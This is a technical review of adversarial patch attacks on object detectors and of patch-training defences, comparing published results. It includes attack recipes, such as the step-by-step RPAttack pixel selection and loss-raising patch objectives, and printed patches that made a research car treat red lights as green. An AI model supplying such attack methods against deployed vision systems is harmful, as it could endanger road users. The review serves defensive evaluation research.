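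However, Liu and colleagues didn't remove false boxes, so we can't tell from the mAP alone how many objects the detectors missed. Under a 20×20 patch that imitated a television, AP for dogs, people and sofas was exactly 9.09 per cent, or one eleventh. The original VOC metric averages precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100 per cent, so a score of one eleventh probably means that the most confident detections were correct but the detector found fewer than a tenth of the objects. For these classes, at least, most of the drop in AP seems to have come from missed objects rather than false boxes.

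Patch position made little difference in their tests. A patch imitating a bicycle lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 25.14 per cent in the fixed corner and 25.51 per cent at random positions. The imitated class mattered much more. A patch imitating a cow lowered mAP to 0.38 per cent, while one imitating a boat lowered it only to 33.50 per cent.

Lee and Kolter's *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* reports a serious flaw in DPatch. The optimisation did not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so the patches contained colours that cannot be stored in an image file or printed. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without this restriction, and also tested their own attack. Without a patch, the detector's mAP on COCO was 55.4 per cent.

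| Attack | mAP, impossible colours allowed | mAP, valid colours only |
|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The two columns differ in more than the restriction. The first test used a fixed 120×120 patch in the corner of a 416×416 image. In the second, the patch varied in position, size, rotation and brightness, which makes the attacker's task harder.

Lee and Kolter attribute their better results to their training objective. DPatch optimises the patch to look like an object, but a detector can detect the patch as an object and still detect everything else. Lee and Kolter's attack instead raises the detector's ordinary training loss. Every grid cell with a real object contributes to that loss, so the surest way to raise it is to make the detector miss the real objects.

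Part of the fall from 55.4 to 13.8 per cent has other causes, though. The patch could land on top of objects, and false boxes still counted against the detector. The patch developed zebra stripes, and zebras had the lowest AP of any class under the attack (1.27 per cent), which is consistent with the detector reporting zebras at the patch. Lee and Kolter also say that DPatch with valid colours was only marginally better than a random image. If so, a patch with no adversarial content lowers the score by up to about 16 points, and the adversarial pattern accounts for the other 26.

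They printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam connected to YOLOv3. It suppressed detections of objects that it didn't touch, including moving ones, but its influence weakened with distance. At the side of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it still failed to suppress the most confident detections. This was a demonstration without a success rate, but it suggests that Liu and colleagues concluded too quickly that position doesn't matter, at least for printed patches.

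### Printed backgrounds around aircraft

The most extensive printed tests of off-object patches involve model aircraft photographed from above. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, built 1:400-scale scenes with 18 model aircraft and tested 20 detectors. Their patch is a printed sheet placed under the aircraft, so the pattern surrounds the aircraft without covering any of it. They compared it with APPA, an earlier attack by the same group, which puts a patch either on the aircraft or beside it.

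The table shows the average confidence with which five of the detectors found the aircraft, each tested with a patch the attacker had optimised against that detector. Confidence below 0.2 counts as zero.

| Detector | No patch | APPA, on the aircraft | APPA, beside it | CBA, around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
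| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |

Printed patches beside the aircraft had little effect, while the pattern surrounding the aircraft hid nearly all of them from four of the five detectors. To check whether size and position alone explained this, Lian and colleagues put APPA's pattern around the aircraft in the same way. It hardly affected the detections, so the particular pattern matters. A patch optimised against the small detector YOLOv5n also worked on others, lowering the average confidence to 0.128 for Faster R-CNN and 0.029 for the Swin Transformer.

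The success of the surrounding pattern is little evidence of whether distant patches work, because the pattern touches the aircraft's outline on every side. It can disturb the small local filters that respond to edges, much as camouflage would, even if the detector's receptive field is narrow.

Patches beside the aircraft appeared much more effective in digital tests. Lian and colleagues measured these results with AP, counting whatever a detector found on clean images as correct, so the score without an attack was 1. APPA's patch beside the aircraft lowered AP to 0.207 for YOLOv2 and 0.303 for Faster R-CNN. With the printed version, the detectors' average confidences were 0.771 and 0.968, respectively. AP and average confidence aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the attack lost much of its strength in printing and photography. CBA's digital test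 also placed the patch beside the aircraft instead of around it, and there CBA was weaker than APPA against YOLOv2 (0.626) and about as strong against Faster R-CNN (0.288). Its advantage in print therefore seems to come largely from surrounding the target.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the whole background. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) kept the labelled objects in COCO photographs and filled everything else with a single universal pattern. The mAP of YOLOv5x, a large detector, fell from 0.689 to 0.261. Random noise in the same area lowered it only to 0.593, so most of the fall came from the adversarial pattern. The attack's transfer to other detectors looks weaker when compared with random noise. The pattern made for YOLOv5x lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.661 to 0.547, but noise alone lowered it to 0.574.

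This is an extreme off-object attack, because it can change far more pixels than any sticker could cover. It still failed on some objects, mostly those with other objects around them, such as a phone in front of a person or passengers inside a bus. The attack did not alter those neighbouring objects, so less of the adversarial pattern was close to the target.

### Patches under traffic lights

In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) tested off-object patches on a test track. They placed a square patch directly under each traffic light, where a poster might hang, and tried to make detectors report red lights as green. The attack is meant to change only the reported colour, not to hide the light or add a false box. The researchers chose this goal because a car with a stored map of traffic lights would detect a missing one.

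The digital tests covered YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 on four datasets, which averaged between two and seven lights per image. Every light had its own copy of the patch, two to three times as wide as the light. YOLOv7 was slightly easier to fool. In images with several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones because the patches under them were also larger. Pavlitska and colleagues show examples of successful attacks but give no success rates for either the digital or the printed tests.

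The first printed test used a mobile traffic light like those used at roadworks. Without a patch, YOLOv7 detected it almost perfectly, with an mAP of 0.996. A 45×45 cm patch failed to suppress detection of the red light as the camera moved further away, while 60×60 and 75×75 cm patches worked about equally well at every distance tested. One version of the attack made the detector report a green light in the digital images, but when printed it only suppressed detection of the red one.

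The second printed test used a self-driving research car that combined YOLOv8 detections from several cameras with a map and with earlier frames. Of the three patch sizes tested, 80×80 cm worked best. In overcast weather it sometimes made the car treat a red light as green and drive on, but under a bright, clear sky it only slightly lowered the system's confidence. Within 7 metres of the light, the system sometimes recovered the correct colour, which made the car alternate between driving on and braking hard. Within 2 metres it always recovered, but too late for the car to stop before the line. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, a patch under one of them had no effect on the car's decision because the system relied on the others.

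An attacker who faces a system like the one in the last result needs a patch at every relevant light, so a test with only one patch would make the system look safer than it is.

### Thin lines and scattered pixels

The best-known scattered attacks on detectors came from a 2020 competition run by Alibaba and Tsinghua University. Entrants had to hide every object in 1,000 COCO photographs, each 500×500 pixels. They could change at most 5,000 pixels (2 per cent) per image, in no more than ten connected regions.

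In *DPAttack*, which finished second, Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) drew a grid of thin lines, or another sparse shape they called an asteroid, at the centre of each box the detector had predicted on the clean image. They kept the shape fixed and adjusted only its colours until no class score in any box exceeded the detection threshold. They chose thin lines to cross many cells of the network's feature map while covering few pixels. The attack counted as successful only if the detector found nothing in the image.

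| Shape | YOLOv4, success | YOLOv4, pixels changed | Faster R-CNN, success | Faster R-CNN, pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one line each way | 75% | 0.45% | 15.3% | 0.55% |
| Grid, two lines each way | 100% | 0.87% | 61.5% | 1.10% |
| Grid, three lines each way | 100% | 1.29% | 86.5% | 1.47% |
| Grid, four lines each way | 100% | 1.54% | 84.6% | 1.63% |
| Asteroid, full size | 100% | 1.14% | 78.8% | 1.27% |

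These rates may be based on fewer images than the competition's 1,000. Every rate below 100 per cent corresponds to a whole number of images out of 52 (45 out of 52 is 86.5 per cent, and 44 is 84.6). If that is the sample size, the results for three and four lines on Faster R-CNN differ by one image. When Wu, Dai and Xia chose the best-scoring shape for each image, the success rates were 98.3 per cent on YOLOv4 and 76.5 per cent on Faster R-CNN, with just under 1 per cent of the pixels changed. They attribute Faster R-CNN's greater resistance to its smaller receptive fields and to its second stage, which pools features from the whole of a proposed region and so reduces the effect of a few corrupted features.

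Wu, Dai and Xia scattered the pieces but kept them on the objects, inside the boxes, because the gradients of the loss were larger there than in the background.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPAttack*, let the attack choose its own pixels. It proceeds in four steps:

1. The attacker changes all the pixels inside the predicted boxes until the detectors find nothing, and adds up the gradients along the way to see which places matter most.
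2. The attacker restores the original image, divides each box into small squares, and draws a grid of lines in the five squares with the largest total gradient.
3. While the detectors still find objects, the attacker adds another patch every 100 rounds at the place where the current gradient is largest. Once the number of detections stops falling, the attacker removes pixels that have changed by less than a third of the average.
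4. At the end, the attacker restores any remaining pixels that make no difference to the result.

On the PASCAL VOC test images, this hid every object from both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN by changing an average of 0.32 per cent of the pixels. In a typical VOC photograph of 500×375 pixels, that is about 600 pixels, the area of a 24×25 block. The same altered image had to fool both detectors.

Huang and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing the pixels, using only images with sheep. In three of the comparisons, the budget was always 2 per cent of the image, and the attacker could use either any number of connected regions or at most ten. These come close to a test of scattering with a constant pixel budget, which is rare for detectors. The table shows the percentage of detections that each attack removed:

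| Choice of pixels | YOLOv4, no limit | YOLOv4, at most ten regions | Faster R-CNN, no limit | Faster R-CNN, at most ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 60.4 |
| Centres of the boxes | 98.0 | 98.7 | 72.9 | 81.6 |
| Largest gradients at the start | 94.3 | 98.9 | 89.2 | 95.0 |

More scattering made the attack much stronger when the attacker chose the pixels at random, but slightly weaker on YOLOv4 and clearly weaker on Faster R-CNN when the attacker aimed at the objects. A likely reason is that ten random regions can miss some of the sheep, while thousands of random pixels will touch nearly all of them. If every object already has a piece of the patch on it, breaking the pieces up further doesn't help. As with the classifiers, scattering helps mainly when it lets the attacker reach more of the important places, and a picture with several objects has more of them.

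The full method, which adds and removes pixels during the attack, did better than all of these with a fraction of the pixels. With no limit on the number of regions, it removed every detection using about 0.33 per cent of the pixels. With at most ten regions, it used about 0.6 per cent and removed 99.7 per cent of YOLOv4's detections and 98.4 per cent of Faster R-CNN's.

Both scattered attacks were purely digital and made a new pattern for each image. A camera would blur such thin lines unless it was very close, so the tiny pixel limits are a poor guide to how large a set of printed stickers would have to be. Neither study compares its lines with a single solid square of the same area.

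### From these detectors to patch-trained ones

Most of the detectors in these experiments are now outdated. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLOv2 from 2016, YOLOv3 from 2018 and YOLOv4 from 2020. The newest one attacked, YOLOv8, came out in 2023. The exact scores may not hold for current models, but a distant patch can still affect how an object is detected in any detector that processes the whole image at once. That includes transformers, and the Swin Transformer was no safer than the other aerial detectors against a printed background. Pavlitska and colleagues also tested RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector, on clean images of their mobile traffic light, and one version reached an mAP of 0.993. They used YOLOv7 for the printed attacks on that light.

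Patch training could change these results in either direction. Training patches on or near people, like those of Bayer and colleagues and Li and colleagues, do little to teach the network to ignore a pattern in an empty corner. But a patch on one person is an off-object patch for the person standing next to them, so patch training on crowded scenes exposes the detector to some nearby off-object patches.

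Results from the scattered attacks are even harder to extrapolate to patch-trained detectors. As with the stop-sign stickers, patch training may move the weak spots, so a fair test would have to repeat the whole search on the trained detector.

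## Patch-defended detectors tested by patch placement

Detectors trained on background patches can resist new background patches, and detectors trained on patches worn by people can partly resist new patches on people. Nobody knows whether either protection carries over to the other placement, because researchers have almost always tested patches in the same kind of place as the training patches. Some researchers reused old patches instead of optimising new ones against the defended detector, which can make a defence look stronger than it is.

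### Training with patches in the background

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) ran the most thorough test of patch training with off-object patches in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. They trained a YOLOv3 detector to find traffic lights while a patch lay elsewhere in the street scene.

They wanted protection against universal patches, which are slow to make because one pattern has to work on many images. Their own test attacks take 4,000 optimisation steps each. A trainer can't repeat that after every change to the detector's weights, but a patch that never changes soon becomes too easy. Their method, meta adversarial training, keeps a set of stored patches and improves each one a little whenever it is in use. Every stored patch has its own target class and step size, which discourages the patches from all exploiting the same weakness. A training step goes like this:

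1. The trainer picks an image, a stored patch and a position at random.
2. Starting from the stored patch, the trainer takes K gradient steps to make the pattern more harmful on that image.
3. The trainer updates the detector's weights using the image with the improved patch.
4. The trainer moves the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one.

The last step follows this rule:

`P_new = (1 - s) * P + s * Q`

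P is the stored patch, Q is the patch after K gradient steps, and s is 0.25. If a pixel is 0.40 in P and 0.60 in Q, its new stored value is 0.45. Because Q fits one image, moving only a quarter of the way towards it helps the stored patch work across many images. With K = 3, as in the traffic-light experiment, each training step takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The detectors had ten stored patches. Each patch measured 64×64 pixels in a 1280×704 image, or 0.45 per cent of the area, and the trainer made sure that it never overlapped a traffic light. For the test, Metzen and colleagues optimised new patches against each finished detector, varying the starting pattern, step size, loss and smoothness. The table gives the worst result for each score:

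| Training | Recall, no patch | Recall, attacked | mAP, no patch | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| One patch, one gradient step at a time | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Ten stored patches, starting as noise | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Ten stored patches, starting as image crops | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Patch training works here, but the mAP figures overstate how much it helps with objects far from the patch. The ordinary detector's mAP fell by more than three quarters, while its recall fell by only about a fifth. Most of the damage therefore came from false boxes, usually on or near the patch. Some patches had come to resemble traffic lights. Recall is the better measure of a patch's effect at a distance, and patch training reduced the loss of recall from 0.10 to 0.02 or 0.03.

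The difference between 0.35 and 0.38 deserves little weight, because gaps of a few hundredths could easily come from chance or minor settings. A version of meta adversarial training with one stored patch and one gradient step is nearly the same as the method in the table's second row, yet its mAP under attack was 0.17 instead of 0.26.

The test patches covered the same range of positions as the training patches, up to 512 pixels sideways and 282 pixels vertically from the centre of the image, so none came within 96 pixels of the left or right edge. No test used several patches or placed a patch on a traffic light. A 64×64 patch would probably hide a small light completely, so a test on lights would need smaller patches. The only test of other patch sizes used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs for classifiers. There, meta adversarial training on 24×24 patches beat the alternatives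 for all patches smaller than 40×40 pixels.

### Attacks that make a defence look better than it is

The patch-trained traffic-light detectors would have looked equally good under a weaker attack. Their mAP was between 0.38 and 0.40 against patches that started as random noise, with no smoothing, but ranged from 0.17 to 0.39 when Metzen and colleagues restricted the attack to smooth patterns. The unrestricted attack could also have produced those patterns, so the restriction strengthened the attack only by making effective patches easier to find.

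The Tiny ImageNet classifiers overfitted to weak attacks even more. A classifier trained on a single, continually updated patch had an accuracy of 41 per cent against patches that started as noise, but 9 per cent against patches that started from a piece of a real photograph. Meta adversarial training had the same weakness when its stored patches started as noise. Its accuracy was 56 per cent against noise-based attacks and 23 per cent against the strongest attack. Starting the stored patches from photographs raised accuracy against the strongest attack to 53 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for an ordinary classifier.

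None of these attacks changed the number of patches or moved them to a new kind of location. A detector can therefore fail a placement test just because the new patches have unfamiliar patterns. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to optimise new patches at the training positions.

### Making the detector ignore the background

Saha and colleagues lowered YOLOv2's mAP by about 20 points with corner patches. They tried to remove the cause of this weakness with two main defences that train the detector to rely less on an object's surroundings. Neither defence uses adversarial patches in training.

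One is a penalty on gradients outside the object's box. For each detected object, the trainer calculates how strongly its confidence score y depends on each position (i, j) in an intermediate layer A of the network:

`b(i, j) = sum over channels k of |dy / dA(i, j, k)|`

`penalty = - (sum of b inside the box) / (sum of b everywhere)`

If 70 per cent of the total sensitivity lies inside the box, the penalty is −0.7. Training adds this penalty to the detector's ordinary loss, so reducing the loss encourages the network to move the penalty towards −1, where all the sensitivity lies inside the box. The permitted area scales with the object, unlike a fixed limit on the receptive field.

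The other defence changes the training images. The trainer cuts an object out of one photograph, pastes it into another at the same position and blurs its edges. A boat may appear in a living room, where the background doesn't help identify it.

These are the mAP scores, in per cent, with a new universal patch for each detector and object class:

| Training | No patch | Patch in the corner | Loss |
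|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps per patch | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps per patch | 64.0 | 41.6 | 22.5 |
| Out-of-context objects | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the box | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |

Out-of-context training removes most of the patch's effect, but it lowers the score on clean images by 11 points, so its score under attack is only 4 points above the ordinary detector's. The gradient penalty lowers the clean score by less than one point and halves the drop under attack. The rest of the drop probably remains because each position in the intermediate layer already contains information from a wide area of the image, so a patch outside the box can change the values inside it before the penalty has any influence.

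Adversarial training did worse than no defence, even though the training patches apparently lay in the same corner as the test patches. The 2,000-step version ran for almost six days and still did badly on clean images, so it was probably undertrained. Thirty steps are also probably too few to make a strong patch from scratch. Starting from stored patches avoids this problem, which may be why Metzen and colleagues succeeded with three steps per image. The failure is therefore weak evidence against patch training in general.

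### When the patch is on the object

A detector that ignores the background has no defence against a patch on a person's chest. The patch lies inside the box, where the gradient penalty encourages the detector to rely on what it sees. The shares of sensitivity add up to one, so reducing the background's share increases the share inside the box, including any part under a patch. The detector also has less other evidence to use when a patch hides part of the object.

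Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, used the gradient penalty as a baseline for their own defence. They retrained Faster R-CNN and tested it on INRIA, a set of photographs of people, with ready-made patches on several people per image. Averaged within each group of patches, the mAP scores were:

| Patches on people | No defence | Gradient penalty | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.951 | 0.713 | 0.961 |
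| Three natural-looking patches from KDAT's training | 0.568 | 0.483 | 0.917 |
| Three new natural-looking patches | 0.554 | 0.452 | 0.901 |
| Four new patches designed for printing | 0.529 | 0.291 | 0.782 |

The detector with the gradient penalty did worse than the undefended one on eight of the ten patches, mostly because it was already 24 points worse on clean images. Across all ten patches, it kept 56 per cent of its clean score, while the undefended detector kept 58 per cent. The penalty therefore gave no protection, as expected, but it didn't make the detector much more vulnerable. The large drop on clean images, which Saha and colleagues did not see with YOLOv2, suggests that the penalty was poorly tuned for this detector.

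A later test in *AntiStyler* (Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. With one patch on the most confidently detected object in each COCO photograph, the gradient penalty raised mAP under attack by 5 to 12 points, for example from 16.6 to 22.9 per cent for Faster R-CNN and from 29.0 to 41.2 per cent for DETR, a transformer-based detector.

The number of patched objects could explain the difference. In the INRIA test, several people in an image could each have a patch. In the COCO test, only one object had a patch, which was off-object for every other object in the photograph. A defence that protects the other objects raises the overall mAP even if it doesn't help the patched one. Another possible reason is that any retraining might have weakened the patches, since the attackers seem to have optimised them against undefended detectors. Separate scores for patched and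 unpatched objects would show how much each explanation matters.

### Training with patches on people

In *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), Ji, Feng and colleagues rejected the gradient penalty because it applies only when the patch doesn't cover the object. Instead, they trained YOLOv2 on images of people wearing patches. In each of three rounds, they made patches against the current detector, pasted them onto people in the images and retrained the detector.

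New patches on people lowered the undefended detector's AP from 88.0 to 33.9 per cent. After one, two and three rounds of patch training, the detectors scored 58.6, 56.4 and 61.7 per cent against patches made specifically for them. Patch training recovered about half of the loss and lowered AP on clean images by only 1 or 2 points, but rounds after the first added little improvement.

Their preferred version, Ad-YOLO, adds a "patch" class so that the detector can report both a person and the patch they are wearing. It was trained on 160 stored patches and scored 80.3 per cent against a new one. The attack lowered the detector's objectness score but did not try to make the detector label the person as a patch. The extra class makes that mistake possible, so a fully adaptive attack should also try to cause it.

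Bayer and colleagues ran up to five such rounds on YOLOv10, a much newer detector. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, adversarial patches lowered AP by an average of 0.10 more than grey squares did, and by up to 0.16 more. With three new patches per round, the detectors improved, but each retrained detector did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough to protect a detector against these patches. In training, the patches on people measured 75 to 90 per cent of the box's shorter side, compared with 50 per cent in the main test.

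### KDAT's claim about location

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues say that KDAT improves robustness "regardless of the patch's location". The method starts with two copies of an existing detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays frozen and processes clean images. The student processes the same images with and without patches, and learns to match the teacher's outputs. For the internal features, the student's target is the features of an image with a black shape in place of the patch. This trains the student to ignore the patch instead of inferring what is behind it.

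The claim is plausible because nothing in this procedure depends on where the patch is, but the published results don't compare positions. The COCO patches varied in shape and size. The INRIA patches were on people in both training and testing. Many INRIA images contained several patches, but each was on a different person, so the experiment doesn't test several patches on one object or patches in the background.

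Yankelev and colleagues, some of whom also worked on KDAT, later confirmed that the method helps against patches on objects. On the COCO images with one patch each, KDAT raised mAP under attack by 7 to 15 points. For DETR, however, the gradient penalty did better than KDAT against one of the three attacks (41.2 vs 37.9 per cent) and about as well against another.

KDAT looks much weaker against an attacker who adapts, and much of its apparent robustness seems to be against patches made for a different model. Its training patches came from attacks on the original detector and stayed fixed while the student learned. To test the finished detectors, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues made a new 75×75 patch for each of 100 images and counted the optimisation steps until it worked. Among successful attacks, KDAT raised the average from 325 to 351 steps for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 for DETR,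 an increase of only 8 to 11 per cent.

### New patterns at familiar positions

*IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) shows an even clearer gap between old and new patches. Its method produces varied training patches quickly. It optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images, saves it, then continues from the saved patch on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one.

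They trained a YOLOv5 detector on COCO images with 50 of these patches at random positions, mixed with an equal number of clean images. Then they repeated the attack on the trained detector to make new patches:

| Detector and patches | Attack success | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 0.621 | 0.263 |
| Patch-trained detector, patches from training | 0.162 | 0.755 |
| Patch-trained detector, new patches | 0.588 | 0.300 |

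Nearly all of the protection disappeared when the patches were new. The result for familiar patches is also suspiciously good, because it is higher than the same detector's mAP of 0.468 on clean images, and patches shouldn't improve detection. Most likely, the test reused training images, which the detector had partly memorised.

According to *IPG*, the patches covered 25 to 30 per cent of the image, so at random positions they must often have overlapped objects. Random noise of the same kind already had a success rate of 0.525 against the ordinary detector, so only about 0.1 of the adversarial patches' success can be due to the optimised pattern, and the rest is mostly obstruction. Lee and colleagues don't state the number of patches per image or separate on-object from off-object positions.

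If this detector had been trained on single patches, it would have failed on new single patches as well as new scattered ones. Testing it only on the scattered ones would have made scattering look like the cause of the failure.

### Eleven defences on pedestrians

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of patch defences for detectors. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and focuses on patches that hide pedestrians. Most of the defences look for the patch and cover or blur it before the image reaches the detector. Only Ad-YOLO comes from patch training, and it seems to be used as a separate patch finder, since the paper reports Ad-YOLO results for all 11 detectors. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about patch-trained detectors.

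One of its experiments varies the number of patches from one to three. These are some of the AP scores for people, in per cent:

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, three patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 71.1 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 80.9 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 |

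PAD uses a large image-segmentation model to outline the patch, and NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like ordinary images. Ad-YOLO lost 7.2 and 7.4 points when the number of patches rose to three, more than any other defence in the comparison. But the undefended detectors also lost 5.1 and 7.2 points, so hardly any of Ad-YOLO's loss is specific to the defence. Zheng and colleagues describe the settings only by the number of patches. If every patch was the same size, the larger total area could account for the whole decline.

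An unfamiliar pattern lowered Ad-YOLO's AP far more than two additional patches did. Its AP was 18.3 and 8.2 per cent against two kinds of patch designed for clothing, compared with 63 to 73 per cent against five other kinds. Retraining on a much larger collection that still excluded the clothing patches raised the two scores to 22.4 and 37.5 per cent. SAC, which trains a separate network to outline patches, improved from 4.2 to 71.3 per cent on the first kind, so variety in the training patches can help greatly, although it helped Ad-YOLO little on that kind.

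Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to defeat. LGS smooths areas of sharp contrast, so an attacker could bypass it with a smooth patch. PAD remained largely robust, but it takes about 32 seconds per image. Zheng and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to its complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. The result may therefore reflect a weakness of the attack more than a strength of the defence, and an attack that needs no gradients would be a fairer test.

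### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to train a detector on on-object patches and then attack it with newly optimised off-object ones, or to do the reverse. The tests of patch training with a reasonably clear placement look like this:

| Detector | Training patches | Test patches |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | Off the traffic lights | Same range of background positions |
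| Saha and colleagues, adversarial training | Apparently in the top-left corner | Top-left corner |
| Ji and colleagues | On people | On people |
| Bayer and colleagues | Anywhere inside a person's box | Centre of the box, plus copies at random positions |
| Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, INRIA | On people | On people |

This is partly because most defenders prepared for patches that overlap their target. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* observed in 2019 that nearly all printed attacks until then had been of that kind. Li and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, also wrote in 2025 that adversarial training against printable attacks on detectors had received only limited study.

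Protection might transfer better from on-object to off-object patches than in the other direction, though this is only a guess. Training with on-object patches in crowded scenes already includes some patches on neighbouring objects, while a detector trained only with background patches never sees an object partly hidden by a patch.

Bayer and colleagues could test half of it with their existing detectors by removing the patches on people from the test images, keeping the background copies and optimising new patterns for those positions. Metzen and colleagues could test the other half by attacking their traffic-light detectors with small patches on the lights, using plain grey patches as a control.

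## Training on scattered pieces and on several attack types

If a patch-trained model fails against scattered patches because it saw none in training, the obvious remedy is to add some to its training images. Nobody appears to have tried this with patches that are far apart. The closest attempt for detectors is Li and colleagues' PBCAT, which cuts each training patch into small pieces and keeps half of them, all within one square on the object. PBCAT makes detectors much more robust to patches on people, but its gains seem to come from how it chooses the pieces and from faint noise it adds to the whole image. The published results show no clear benefit from scattering alone.

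### How PBCAT makes a training image

PBCAT builds each training image in these steps:

1. For each object, the trainer decides with a probability of 50 per cent whether to add a patch.
2. The trainer places a square at random inside the object's box, more often near the middle than near the edges. Its sides are 28 per cent as long as the box's diagonal.
3. The trainer divides the square into an 8×8 grid and calculates the average size of the loss gradient in each of the 64 pieces.
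4. The trainer keeps the 32 pieces with the largest averages and restores the original picture in the others.
5. The trainer adds faint noise, also optimised to raise the loss, to every pixel of the image.

In one line, the result is:

`x' = x + M * p + g`

Here p is the patch pattern, g is the noise, and the mask M is 1 in the chosen pieces and 0 elsewhere. The noise can change a pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps out of 255 and the patch by at most 64, though a real sticker has no such limit. PBCAT adds the pattern to the picture instead of covering the picture with it, so the object remains partly visible through the patch.

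The pieces stay close together. Unless the 32 squares kept from the 8×8 grid form a chessboard pattern, some of them share an edge, so in practice many pieces merge into larger, irregular shapes. They also all stay inside the original square. For a person whose box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, that square covers about 23 per cent of the box, and the chosen pieces cover about 12 per cent.

In principle, training on pieces of a square should add nothing to training on the whole square, because a model that is robust to every pattern in the square is also robust to any pieces of it. If training on the pieces still works better, the reason has to be practical. For example, the attack used in training may be too weak to make good use of the whole square, or the network may learn more when half of what the square would have covered stays visible.

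### Saving computation

Instead of finishing each patch before updating the weights, PBCAT uses a cheaper scheme called free adversarial training. One backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels, so the trainer updates the model, the patch and the noise together. With G as the gradient for the pixels, the updates are:

`p = clip(p + 8/255 * sign(G), -64/255, 64/255)`

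`g = clip(g + 4/255 * sign(G), -4/255, 4/255)`

The noise and the patch both start at zero. The noise can reach its limit in one update, while the patch needs eight updates in the same direction. The trainer therefore uses each batch of images eight times in a row and makes an eighth as many passes over the data to compensate. It also uses the same gradient to rank the pieces, so choosing them needs no extra passes through the network.

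Training Faster R-CNN this way on COCO took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise alone. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of detector with 30 optimisation steps per attack, and a single pass over COCO took about 32 hours. They used ten older GPUs, so the comparison is rough, but the time saving is large.

Li and colleagues' comparison overstates how much computation PBCAT saves. By their formula, the search of Rao and colleagues would need 625 passes with 25 rounds and four directions on an image with five objects, while PBCAT needs one. But this compares a complete attack with a single update. The formula also multiplies the older method's passes by the number of objects, although one backward pass can provide gradients for all the patches in an image.

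### Whole squares, random pieces and chosen pieces

Li and colleagues tested their detectors with three attacks, each optimised against the finished detector. AdvPatch puts a square patch on people in the INRIA photographs. AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover a person's clothes with a pattern, which in AdvCaT resembles camouflage. For these two, they rendered a person in 3D and placed the figure in 130 background scenes. The table shows AP in per cent at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

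| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole squares only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole squares and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random pieces and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Largest-gradient pieces and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues give the full method an AdvTexture score of 60.2 in their main results but 63.3 in their tests of individual components. The other two scores are identical in both places, so they probably tested the same detector and either reran the attack or made an error in one table. Their headline improvement of 29.7 points over noise-only training uses the lower score.

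Training on whole squares alone gave no protection, even against square patches. This is odd because Ji and colleagues recovered about half of the lost AP by training on patches worn by people. The limit of 64 brightness steps may explain the difference. If the limit also applied here, the detector was trained on fairly faint patches and then tested on patches of any colour.

Adding noise to the whole squares raised AP under AdvPatch by 37 points. The combination also beat noise alone by almost 17 points, so the squares contributed too. Against the clothing patterns, however, the combination did worse than noise alone.

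Replacing whole squares with random pieces lowered AP by 14 points under AdvPatch and 11 under AdvTexture, but raised it by 27.5 under AdvCaT. These changes can't be attributed to scattering, because the random pieces also cover only half the area. A fair test would compare the pieces with a solid square of the same total area.

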